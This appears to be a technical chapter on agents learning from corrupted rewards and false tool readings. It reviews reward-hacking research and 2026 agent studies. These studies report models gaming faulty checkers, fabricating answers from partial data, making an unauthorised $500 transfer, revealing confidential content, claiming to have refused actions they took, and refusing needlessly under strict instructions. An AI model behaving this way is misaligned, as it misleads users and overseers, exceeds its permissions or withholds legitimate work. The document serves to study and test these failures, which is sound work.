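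## Signals that report value itself

So far the plant agent has known how bad a shutdown or a leak would be. Many agents instead have to learn what is valuable from a signal, such as a customer's rating or the score of a test suite. In *reinforcement learning*, this signal is a *reward*, a number that the agent receives after each step and learns to increase. A reward can be wrong, as an alarm can, but a wrong reward is harder to notice because the agent uses it to judge its own results.

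### A sensor that sticks at its maximum

Suppose the plant can run in many modes, and a sensor rates the quality of the product in each mode from 0 to 1. In one mode, heat makes the sensor stick at 1. An agent that aims at a high reading will choose this mode and stay in it. It would even spend resources to jam the sensor in another mode. An agent that treats the reading as evidence of quality has no reason to jam the sensor, because a jammed sensor provides no such evidence.

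This second agent's choice after a reading of 1 depends on what it knows about the sensor. Suppose it knows that the sensor sticks at 1 in 10% of modes, that 2% of modes have a true quality of 1, and that the average quality is 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the sensor is stuck is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02), or 85%. The expected quality is then 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.58, so the agent would prefer a mode that reads 0.9. If the sensor stuck in only one mode in a thousand, the expected quality would be about 0.98, and both agents would choose the mode that reads 1.

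The second agent does better only because it knows how often the sensor sticks. It could not have learned this from the readings alone.

### The corrupt reward model

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, turn this problem into a mathematical model. Each situation s that the agent can be in has a *true reward* between 0 and 1, which measures what the designers actually want. A *corruption function* C converts the true reward into the *observed reward*, the number that the agent receives:

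observed reward in s = C(s, true reward in s)

C leaves the true reward unchanged where the sensor works, and returns 1 where the sensor sticks at its maximum, whatever the true reward is. The agent can see its situation and the reward it receives, but never the true reward. Its regret is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew everything from the start would.

In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Another example is a real case that Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described in 2016. An agent playing a boat-racing game learned to score points by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race.

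### Why no agent can be sure of doing well

Suppose the robot can either stand in the shower or bake cakes in the kitchen. It observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. Two of the possible explanations are that all the readings are honest and that all of them are inverted:

| | Observed reward | True reward if honest | True reward if inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 1 | 0 |
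| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A robot that spends a share x of its time in the shower receives an average reward of x per step if the readings are correct and 1 − x if they are inverted. These add up to 1, so in one case the robot gets at most half the possible reward. More experience doesn't help, because the robot observes the same things in both cases. If it considers the two cases equally probable, the readings have a likelihood ratio of 1 and provide no evidence.

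The general proof pairs every possible world with another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. An agent that has to allow for every possible corruption has a worst-case regret at least half that of the worst possible agent. Everitt and colleagues call this a "No Free Lunch" theorem and conclude that, without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can outperform a random one.

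With the right assumptions, an agent can learn to tell when feedback is correct and when it is inverted. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) tests a learner whose feedback is correct in 70% of episodes and inverted in the rest, depending on a context that the learner can see. The learner never observes the true reward, but it learns to earn about 0.70 per episode, out of a possible 0.729.

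### Careful reasoning from corrupt rewards

Everitt and colleagues next make the problem much easier by assuming that only a few situations are corrupt, most give reasonably high rewards, and the agent can go anywhere and stay there. Even so, an agent that treats rewards purely as evidence can do almost as badly as possible.

Suppose the plant has ten modes that read 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and at most two readings are false. After trying every mode, the agent settles on the one that reads 1. But the readings would be the same if that mode were truly worth 0.1 and the mode that reads 0.1 were truly worth 1. In that case the agent loses 0.9 at every step, the most it could lose. No other mode would be a safe choice, because for each one, some set of true rewards fits the readings and makes that mode the worst. With n modes, the loss per step can reach 1 − 1/n.

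This result covers the worst case. An agent with accurate beliefs about how sensors fail would rarely encounter it, and would do better on average than one that simply aimed for high readings. But in the boat race and the shower, the false readings occurred in exactly the situations the agent preferred, because inflated rewards attract any agent that seeks high rewards.

### Feedback that comes from elsewhere

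In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets information about a situation only while it is in that situation, so nothing contradicts an inflated reading. Everitt and colleagues' first remedy is *decoupled* feedback, which the agent receives about one situation while it is in another. For example, while in the kitchen, the robot could ask a person there whether standing in the shower is useful.

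For example, suppose there are two situations, each worth 0 or 1, and feedback may be corrupt in at most one of them. An ordinary agent observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but if one reading is false, they could also both be 0 or both be 1. Now suppose that in each situation the agent receives feedback about both, and it receives "0 and 1" both times. If the true rewards were anything else, the feedback would have to be corrupt in both situations, which the assumption rules out. The true rewards must therefore be 0 and 1.

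If the feedback in the two places had disagreed, the agent could not have told which was false. If feedback can be corrupt in at most q places, the agent is guaranteed to learn the true reward of a situation when it gets feedback about it in a place known to be safe, or in more than 2q places. In the second case, at most q reports are false, so the majority must be right. The redundant sensors discussed earlier needed mostly independent errors, whereas this guarantee needs a firm limit on how many places can be corrupt.

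The plant's operators could provide a safe place by sending samples from every mode to a laboratory. Everitt and colleagues expect careful human evaluations to meet the condition if the agent receives some of them in a secure setting. They are less confident about agents that infer what people want by watching them, because these agents see only what people do in their current situation, where they may misperceive it. The guarantee also assumes that the error comes from the place where the agent gets the feedback, so it would not help if a supervisor held the same mistaken opinion everywhere.

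### Choosing at random among good-enough options

The second remedy, which the researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, needs no extra feedback. A *quantilising* agent picks at random from the options whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of taking the option with the highest reward.

With the plant's ten modes and a threshold of 0.6, the agent would choose at random among five modes. If all the readings were accurate, it would get 0.8 on average, compared with 1 for always choosing the mode with the highest reading. If the mode that reads 1 were truly worth 0.1, the agent would get 0.62 on average instead of 0.1. Randomness matters because some pattern of corruption would defeat any fixed choice.

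If at most a share c of situations is corrupt, and good situations are as common as the paper assumes, a threshold of 1 − √c limits the expected loss per step to

1 − (1 − √c)²

When one situation in a thousand is corrupt, this is about 0.06. The guarantee is much weaker if the agent must keep moving to collect rewards, and it disappears if every option above the threshold could be corrupt.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) supports holding back when optimizing an imperfect reward. It proves that, under broad conditions, pushing harder towards such a reward either always helps, always hurts, or helps up to a single point and then hurts. An agent still needs outside information to find that point.

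Everitt and colleagues tested quantilising agents in a small grid world. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. The comparison was with Q-learning, a standard method that learns how much reward each action leads to, and a version of it that chooses more randomly. The average true rewards over 100 runs of a million steps were:

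| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with more random choices | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile, with an observed reward of about 0.92. The quantilising agents earned far more true reward on average, but their results varied widely because an agent that picked the corrupt tile stayed there. All three thresholds exclude the empty tiles and admit the rest, so an even choice among the admitted tiles should give an average true reward of 0.45 with one goal tile, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results with two and four goal tiles roughly match these averages, but with one goal tile the two higher thresholds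 fell far short.

### Errors with a known pattern

If rewards are wrong at random and at known rates, an agent can correct for the errors. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, describe the errors with a table of how often each true reward turns into each observed one. For a grader that gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the correction is

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

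where a is the share of bad results that the grader passes and b is the share of good results that it fails. Suppose a is 20% and b is 10%. A pass then counts as 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14 and a fail as −0.2 / 0.7 = −0.29. Good results average 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and bad results average 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, as they should.

The corrected rewards vary more, so the agent needs more experience, up to about twice as much in this example (1 / 0.7²). If the grader passed good and bad results equally often, the formula would divide by zero.

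When the error rates are unknown, the method estimates them by collecting many rewards for the same action in the same situation and treating the most common one as true. With estimated rates, the correction raised average scores on five Atari games by 85% at a noise level of 10% and by 81% at 30%, although scores on two of the games fell at 30%. These results do not contradict the impossibility result, because the method assumes that errors leave the true reward the most common one. That assumption fails for a stuck sensor, which gives the same false reading every time.

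*The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the correction to rewards on a continuous scale. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) adapts it to a common method for training language models, with gains of up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in coding.

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (Sumyk and Kosovan, 2026) describes training agents to operate a desktop computer. A vision-language model judges from the final screenshot whether the agent completed its task. Sumyk and Kosovan measured this judge's error rates on tasks kept out of training and used them to correct its verdicts. Training on the corrected verdicts raised success rates on three benchmarks by an average of 12.6 points, 5.1 points more than training on the raw verdicts.

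Other methods tolerate arbitrary false rewards if they are infrequent. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) lets an adversary choose the false values, and *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also lets it falsify the signal the agent uses to identify the situation it has reached. Everitt and colleagues had left the problem of such false signals open. But in this model a false report has the same limited probability at every step, so the model excludes a sensor that is always wrong in one place.

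### Errors that a learner can find and repeat

Since 2025, much of the research on false rewards has concerned language models trained on answers that a program checks, either by comparing them with a key or by running tests on code. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that when the checker errs at random, learning depends on the share of correct answers it passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. If this difference is positive, errors only weaken the signal, but if it is negative, the model learns the opposite of what its developers want.

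Errors with a pattern can do far more harm. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add decimal numbers and built faults into an otherwise perfect checker. One faulty checker passed any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write code and make up the code's output, and its true success rate fell almost to zero, even though few of its answers had contained the word at first. When the trigger was "Certainly", the model began its replies with that word and mostly still reasoned correctly, so its accuracy stopped improving early but did not fall. A checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed one model's learning, because the model switched to Chinese.

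Using the perfect checker at one step in ten largely fixed the cases where progress had stalled, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept triggering the fault while also reasoning correctly.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies and concludes that how errors are structured matters more than how often they occur. In one study, errors resembling random noise had little effect. The model scored 72% on a mathematics test when 40% of the questions had inverted rewards, compared with 76% without errors. In another study, which used a language model as the judge, the problem resembled that of the robot in the shower. The judge tended to accept the phrase "Thought Process:", and 94% of the trained model's outputs became that phrase.

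Not every loophole has this effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied code tests that accept some incorrect programs and found that the share of incorrect programs among those accepted did not grow during training. It recommends checking the tests before training, because training results can look normal even when the reward is flawed.

Some rewards come from checkers whose fails are nearly always right but whose passes are much less reliable. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) therefore treats a failed answer as a trusted counterexample and a passing answer only as one that the checker has not refuted.

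Developers can learn much more from this work than from the early theory about which errors are dangerous, but it has not produced a general remedy. Gupta and Joshi found that researchers had tested most remedies against only one kind of error, and had not tested the corrections based on error rates against faults that a model can learn to trigger. The evidence is also narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

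### A written goal as evidence

Sometimes the sensor works and the designers have written down the wrong goal. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that an agent should treat the reward function it is given as evidence of what its designers want. They assume that designers tend to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind:

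P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designers are at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. If two reward functions would have led to the same behaviour in training, the written reward gives the agent no reason to prefer one over the other.

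Suppose the plant's designers wrote a reward for output and tested it where the agent could not release gas into the air. Later, the agent can gain 5 by releasing some. The designers might have wanted a penalty of 8 for this or none, and the tests are consistent with both. If the two are equally probable, the expected penalty is 4, so an agent that maximises expected reward will release the gas for an expected gain of 1. Uncertainty about value does not make an agent cautious if it only uses the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent plan for the worst of the plausible reward functions, under which releasing gas would lose 3.

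The experiments used a grid world where a robot had to reach a target. The training maps contained only dirt, grass and targets, but the test maps also contained lava, which the written reward did not cover. A robot that took the reward literally often drove into the lava, while a cautious robot mostly avoided it. In another test, lava gave the same reading as a target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other, and the cautious robot went to a target confirmed by both sensors. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for a target.

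The cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method also fails if none of the reward functions the agent considers is close to the true one. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) follows up by having the agent ask the designer questions, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines questions with cautious planning. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies similar reasoning to language models, and estimates how likely different reward functions are to explain a model's preferences. When the probabilities are widely spread, many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

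### Rewards that the agent cannot always see

A reward can also be missing. In a *monitored decision process*, the agent sees its reward only through a monitor, which sometimes shows nothing. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a supervisor who leaves the room, so the agent stops receiving rewards even though the task has not changed.

Suppose a supervisor at the plant deducts points for leaks during the day and goes home at night. An agent that aims for a high score would ignore leaks at night, when they don't lower its score, but one that treats the score as evidence would still apply what it learned during the day. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) stresses that a missing reward is different from a reward of zero, and that the agent may have to act to see the reward, for example by pressing a button. Like the plant's inspection, this can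 have a downside.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) lists the conditions under which a basic agent of this kind is guaranteed to learn the rewards. The agent must be able to keep revisiting every combination of its own situation and the monitor's, and must have some chance of seeing every reward. Any reward the monitor shows must also be correct. The guarantee therefore covers an absent supervisor but not a mistaken one, the case Everitt and colleagues study.

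### When the evidence cannot settle what is valuable

The dispute between objectivism and perspectivism mostly used examples in which everyone knew what was valuable. Jill did not know which drug was the cure, but she knew that a cure was better than death. The robot in the shower does not know which outcome is better. The plant agent could pay for an inspection to find out whether there was a leak, but the robot could not learn from any number of further readings whether its rewards were accurate or inverted.

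This weakens the earlier argument that an objectivist and a perspectivist would build the same agent. That argument assumed that both would look for the rule with the best average results, which requires knowing how good or bad the result of each act would be in each state. If designers can judge results only through a corrupt signal, even perfect records of millions of shifts may not show which rule actually has the best results. They need another source of information about value, such as laboratory tests or people's considered judgements.

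For a perspectivist, what the robot ought to do depends heavily on its beliefs before it sees any rewards. If it starts out 60% confident that the readings are honest, the shower has an expected true reward of 0.6 and the kitchen 0.4, so it should choose the shower. A robot that starts at 40% should bake cakes in the kitchen, and the rewards will never give either robot a reason to change its mind. The robot also can't follow Jackson's version of perspectivism, which relies on the correct account of value, because its evidence doesn't settle which account is correct.

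## How language-model agents behave when their readings are false

So far the plant agent has followed whatever rule its designer chose, but an agent built on a language model has no such rule built in. It reads each tool result as text and decides what to do next, and it may never consider whether the result is true. In 2026 several research groups gave such agents false or worthless readings and recorded what the agents did.

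### Tool faults and invented answers

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave four agents 30 tasks that involved reading files, querying databases and fetching data from a local web server. They made one tool call go wrong in each run, in one of nine ways, such as timing out, refusing access or returning only some of the rows. Every task had a known answer and a second way to reach it. Another language model sorted the results of 2,100 runs into correct answers, honest failures (the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result) and fabrications (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact).

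| Agent | Fabricated | Correct | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 18.9% | 55.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 62.9% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 33.0% | 48.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 67.6% | 26.9% |

Haiku was correct almost as often as DeepSeek but fabricated answers more than three times as often, so a test that measured only success would have rated them about equal. When an agent admits that it failed, the user knows to look elsewhere, but a fabricated answer looks like a success. In one run, an agent received only half of the rows and reported their sum, 32,000, as the total revenue. The true total was 48,750.

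The kind of fault mattered more than the choice of agent, although neither explained much of the variation between individual runs. Agents fabricated in 38% of runs when a tool returned incomplete but plausible data, but in only 15% when the operating system refused permission to read a file, where 78% of runs ended in honest failure. To test whether the content of the reply caused this difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the faulty call the same and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35% of runs after misleading partial data, 20% after an empty result and 16% after an explicit refusal. The gap between partial data and a refusal was large for DeepSeek (25% against 0%) but small for the smallest Llama model (37% against 33%).

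The proposed explanation is *silent ingestion*, in which the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives them and bases its answer on them. A table with missing rows can look complete, whereas a refusal contains nothing an agent could mistake for data. With incomplete or garbled data, agents repeated the faulty call at most once in 91% of runs, and 28% of those runs ended in fabrication. Repeating the call would probably not have helped, because these faults returned the same damaged result each time, like the stuck needle on the plant's gas sensor. The agent needed a different check, such as comparing the number of rows in the table with the number expected.

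Suppose the plant agent orders an inspection after an alarm, and the report shows no leak but covers only half the pipes. If a leak is equally likely in either half, the probability of one falls from 16% to about 9%. If the agent takes the report as complete, it will keep the plant running, at an expected cost of 8.8. If it notices the gap, it can pay 1 to inspect the other half, which lowers the expected cost to about 1.9.

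Telling agents never to invent data helped only when they could see that something was wrong. The instruction cut fabrication from 15% to 6% when agents were refused permission, but when they received partial data, the rate was 40% with the instruction and 38% without it. Reasoning before acting did more, since removing the agents' written reasoning raised fabrication after partial data from 38% to 52%, although it did not change the share of correct answers across all faults.

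### Checking answers in code

Kaynar and colleagues also added a monitor, built on a stronger language model, that advised the agent after errors and checked its final answer. In an early version, the monitor judged whether the answer was fabricated. It rejected 118 answers, of which 46 were wrong and 39 were correct, because it was judging facts it could not verify.

In the later version, ordinary code does most of the final check. It looks for the answer's main figures in the tool results and rejects the answer if none appear. If the answer is a total, an average or a count, the code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved. The language model checks only whether the agent answered the question it was asked. After a rejection the agent can revise its answer once, so a mistaken rejection need not ruin a good run the way the critic's interruptions often did in the experiments described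 earlier.

With this monitor, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the language model's part of the final check, fabrication was 13.4% and correct answers were 54.7%. This comparison does not show how much the code contributed, because the monitor also gave advice during the runs. The Haiku agent's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points.

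The monitor was least useful against partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38% to 32%. It began checking closely only after a visible error, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. Checking more often would not have been enough, because the code can't test whether the readings are complete. If an agent correctly adds up half the rows, its total still matches the rows it received.

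### Worthless evidence that looks official

In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked twelve models questions that nobody could reliably answer in advance, such as whether a share would close higher in ten trading days. In the tool-fault study, by contrast, the missing information existed somewhere. Each of Aggarwal's models could give a probability, search the web or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted any answer as a commitment and treated declining as correct.

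On 40 such questions, the models committed 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two past prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of market indicators. When the panel plainly belonged to a different asset, they committed only 3.5% of the time, so they rejected visibly irrelevant evidence.

A second experiment, on 24 other events, used false panels that the models had no way to detect. The models committed to an answer 24.5% of the time with a short panel and 37.6% with a full one. The rate was 38.3% when Aggarwal replaced six indicators with the same asset's figures from an earlier date, and 36.8% when every figure came from another date. Real and false panels both made the models more willing to answer, though even the real indicators were of almost no use for predicting the price.

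The effect varied widely between models. Three Claude models produced most of it, committing on 1.4% of the short panels and 40.3% of the full ones, whether the figures were real or entirely false. Three other models committed nearly every time, whichever panel they saw. Four never did, although the scoring program could not read most of the replies from one of these. The models' ranking also changed with the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 committed on 46% of the full panels in this experiment but on none in a set about cryptocurrency, sports and weather, while Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 12.5% to 86%.

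The models' stated probabilities barely moved. Across the original 40 questions, their average distance from 50% was 4.7 points without a panel and 7.7 points with the full one. Aggarwal concludes that the models' beliefs stayed sensible while their actions did not. But an answer of "52%" is hardly a commitment, and the test did not penalize answering. If only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50% counted as commitments, the commitment rate with the full panel would be 7.5%, not 54.0%.

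Some evidence suggests that the answers were harmful. Their average squared error was 0.281, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.250. However, that average comes from 257 answers about only 40 events, and the models agreed with one another 90% of the time, so a few price trends that happened to reverse could have made most of the answers wrong.

The best evidence that the models could have judged better is that they did so when Aggarwal told them to classify each question before acting. With the full panel, they called the question unpredictable 90% of the time, and they almost never committed after doing so. This instruction cut commitment from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough cut it only to 47.6%. When a panel did contain the answer, the models made only one error in 859 answers, so they had not simply failed to understand the figures.

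### A training fix that depended on the format

Aggarwal then trained a small language model on 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Half of the unpredictable cases came with a panel of useless figures. Aggarwal paired each of these with a case whose panel did determine the answer, so the model could not succeed by declining to answer whenever it saw a panel.

The trained model never committed to an answer on the original 40 questions, whatever evidence it was given, and it still answered the questions that could be answered from the data. But it did not always decline the original 40. When it was given two past prices, it responded to 27 of them with a web search, which could not reveal the future.

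The training was much less reliable when the reply format left no room for reasoning. The model always wrote out its reasoning when the format had a place for it, and never did when the format was only a decision and a probability. Across eleven trained versions, accuracy on answerable questions was 89% to 99% in most runs with room for reasoning, but only 46% to 78% without it. Most versions still avoided committing, often by making pointless searches. One version, trained on slightly fewer cases, committed on all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions with the full panel, giving probabilities that were on average 18.5 points from 50%. The formats also differed in other ways, so the lack of room for reasoning may not be the only cause.

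The design has other weaknesses. The weather panels included a real forecast, so a model that repeated it may have been right to answer. In the question sets used to test the training on new subjects, every unpredictable question contained the word "will" and no answerable one did, so a model could have scored perfectly by looking for that word. Aggarwal checked this with 240 further questions and found that the trained model did not simply decline every question about the future. It could still have relied on words such as "fair" and "hidden", which often distinguished the unpredictable questions in that set.

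### Knowing when to hold back

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents stop when something is wrong. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should complete one task in each pair, but the other has a single change that means it should decline or ask a question. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

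Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, with 59.5% of pairs correct, but was statistically tied with Claude Opus 4.7. On average, the models acted correctly in 81% of the tasks they should have completed but correctly held back in only 59% of the tasks they should not have completed. Models that were better at one were not generally better at the other. The models did worst when evidence conflicted, with 28% of pairs correct.

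In three of the eight kinds of task, the reason to stop becomes visible only in a tool result. Liu and colleagues traced 1,637 runs of this kind and found that agents failed to stop in 37% of them. In 74% of these failures, the agent went ahead after the problem had appeared in a tool result. In 23% the problem never appeared, usually because the agent did not look far enough, and in 3% the agent acted too early. The researchers conclude that agents fail mainly because they do not act on what they have seen.

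The data do not fully support that conclusion, because an agent can receive a false reading without recognising that it is false. In one task, agents had to report a person's heart rate, symptoms and location. The location log showed the person moving between two points about 7 kilometres apart within ten minutes, which is too fast for someone on foot. None of the models examined pointed this out. Some called a verification tool that checked only whether the times matched, then treated a pass as proof that all the data were sound. These runs count as cases where the problem had appeared, but nothing suggests that the agents noticed it.

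In other tasks, the agents clearly noticed the problem. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing and then made an unauthorised $500 transfer. GPT-5.4 read out a document's confidentiality label and then produced the protected content. In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, they took the action and then claimed to have refused.

Liu and colleagues tried adding a strict instruction to check every request and stop if any check failed. It had opposite effects on different models:

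| Model | Pairs correct, before and after | Needless refusals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.1% → 62.9% | 5.4% → 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% → 58.2% | 7.6% → 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.1% → 51.2% | 18.8% → 40.7% |

A refusal works like an alarm here, and the instruction works partly by lowering the threshold for refusing. If the plant's bell curves apply, the figures for Opus imply an area under the ROC curve of about 0.89 both before and after the instruction, so Opus became more cautious but no better at telling the two kinds of task apart. Gemini 3 Flash improved, from about 0.85 to 0.91. But the researchers had written the instruction with the benchmark's categories in mind, and a milder, more general version raised Gemini's score less, to 55.6%.

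### Noise in testing and training

Ordinary benchmarks mostly assume that tools work. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to add failures, missing data, errors and misleading content to the tool results in existing benchmarks, while keeping the tasks solvable. In separate tests, they made users' requests vague or inconsistent. On a customer-service benchmark, the average success rate across the models fell from 64% to 42% with faulty tool results and to 56% with the altered requests. On a second benchmark, which covers deliveries and travel bookings, the two kinds of noise lowered success rates by similar amounts. The researchers had tuned the noise to be as harmful as possible to a strong model, so these figures do not show how much noise lowers success rates in ordinary use.

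Training on such faults can help if it is gradual. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, trained agents on a mixture of clean and noisy runs and made the noise harder as the agents learned to cope with it. On simulated delivery tasks, the average success rates of their smaller agent were:

| Training | Noisy test | Clean test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.8% | 13.8% |
| Clean runs only | 16.0% | 21.3% |
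| Clean and noisy runs | 21.5% | 22.3% |
| Noise in every run | 13.3% | 14.8% |

Adding noise to every run removed most of the benefit of training. The mixture worked better, but the test used mostly the same kinds of noise as training, so the agents may not cope as well with new kinds of fault. Success rates also do not show whether an agent learned to recognise false readings or only to recover from their effects.

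Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested agents in a grid game. An agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only nearby squares and may misread them. It can use energy to see further or to reveal hidden squares, much as the plant agent can pay for an inspection. On the smallest grid, GPT-5 mini checked the most early in the game and needed the fewest steps in the games it won. But it won only 34% of its games, while the three other leading models won 48% to 50%, so more checking did not bring more wins. In a separate test, moderate noise seemed to help some models, but each result came from only five games, so one win changes the rate by 20 points.

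### Failing to notice and failing to act

These failures call for different remedies. An agent that adds up half a table, or accepts a check that never covered the doubtful part of the data, hasn't noticed that anything is wrong, so telling it to be honest does not help. It may state its wrong answer with great confidence. It needs a check that can expose the fault, such as an expected number of rows or a second source of data, and room to reason about the data it receives.

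An agent that reports a missing safeguard and then makes the transfer anyway has correctly identified the problem but failed to act on it. A program could help by blocking the transfer until the safeguard is in place. The models that invented values after being refused permission were probably closer to this case, since an instruction to be honest cut how often they did this by more than half.

Aggarwal's models almost always recognised an unpredictable question when told to classify it first. Aggarwal takes this as evidence that they had the right judgement and failed to act on it. But the instruction may have caused them to make a judgement they would not otherwise have made, so the experiment does not show that they judged the question correctly without being told to.

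To help show whether an agent can recognise a false reading, a tester could save a run just after the reading arrives and make two copies. One copy continues as normal, and the other must first say whether the reading can be trusted. If the second copy objects to false readings much more often than to true ones, while the first acts on them anyway, the agent can recognise the fault but does not do so unprompted. If the second copy does not object either, reminding the agent to use its own judgement will not help.

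### A test plan

The faults in a test should look like normal results, because the studies suggest that incomplete tables, old readings and checks of the wrong thing are more dangerous than error messages. The tester should confirm that each fault changes what the agent sees. In the tool-fault study, the partial-data fault had no effect in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example because the result had only one row to begin with. The agent should also have some way to discover the fault. If it has none, a reply that it cannot tell should count as correct.

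Each false reading needs a matching true one, so that an agent cannot pass by distrusting everything. After an alarm at the plant, a basic set of cases might be:

| What the inspection tool returns | Best response |
|---|---|
| A complete report with a leak | Shut down |
| A complete report with no leak | Keep running |
| A report on half the pipes with no leak | Inspect the other half |
| An error message and no report | Inspect again |

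An agent fails the third case if it believes every report and the second if it doubts every report. Tests should treat warnings and refusals the same way. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change file permissions, DeepSeek's success rate after being refused permission rose from 10% to 82%. They count this as recovery, but outside a test the owner may have locked the file deliberately, so some test cases should include a restriction that the agent ought to respect.

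The tester should record the agent's actions separately from its stated probabilities. Aggarwal's results would look alarming if one counted only the answers, but almost harmless if one looked only at the probabilities. Giving every action a cost, as in the plant example, would show whether an answer of 52% led to a harmful decision.

Testers should also penalize needless refusals and weight the results by how common real problems are. With the strict instruction, Claude Opus 4.7 held back in 93% of the tasks where it should have, up from 79%, but its needless refusals rose by 22 percentage points. If half of all tasks contained a problem, this trade-off would be worthwhile when a wrong action was more than about 1.6 times as harmful as a needless refusal. If only one task in a hundred contained a problem, a wrong action would have to be about 156 times as harmful.

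The agent should take the test with the instructions, tools and reply format it will have in use, because a change of format alone may undo what it has learned. It should also repeat each case several times. When Liu and colleagues ran their benchmark three times, GPT-5.5 gave inconsistent results on 16% of the tasks where it should have held back, and Kimi K2.5 on 37%. New models need new tests, because all the agents in these studies are older than the strongest models available at the end of 2026.
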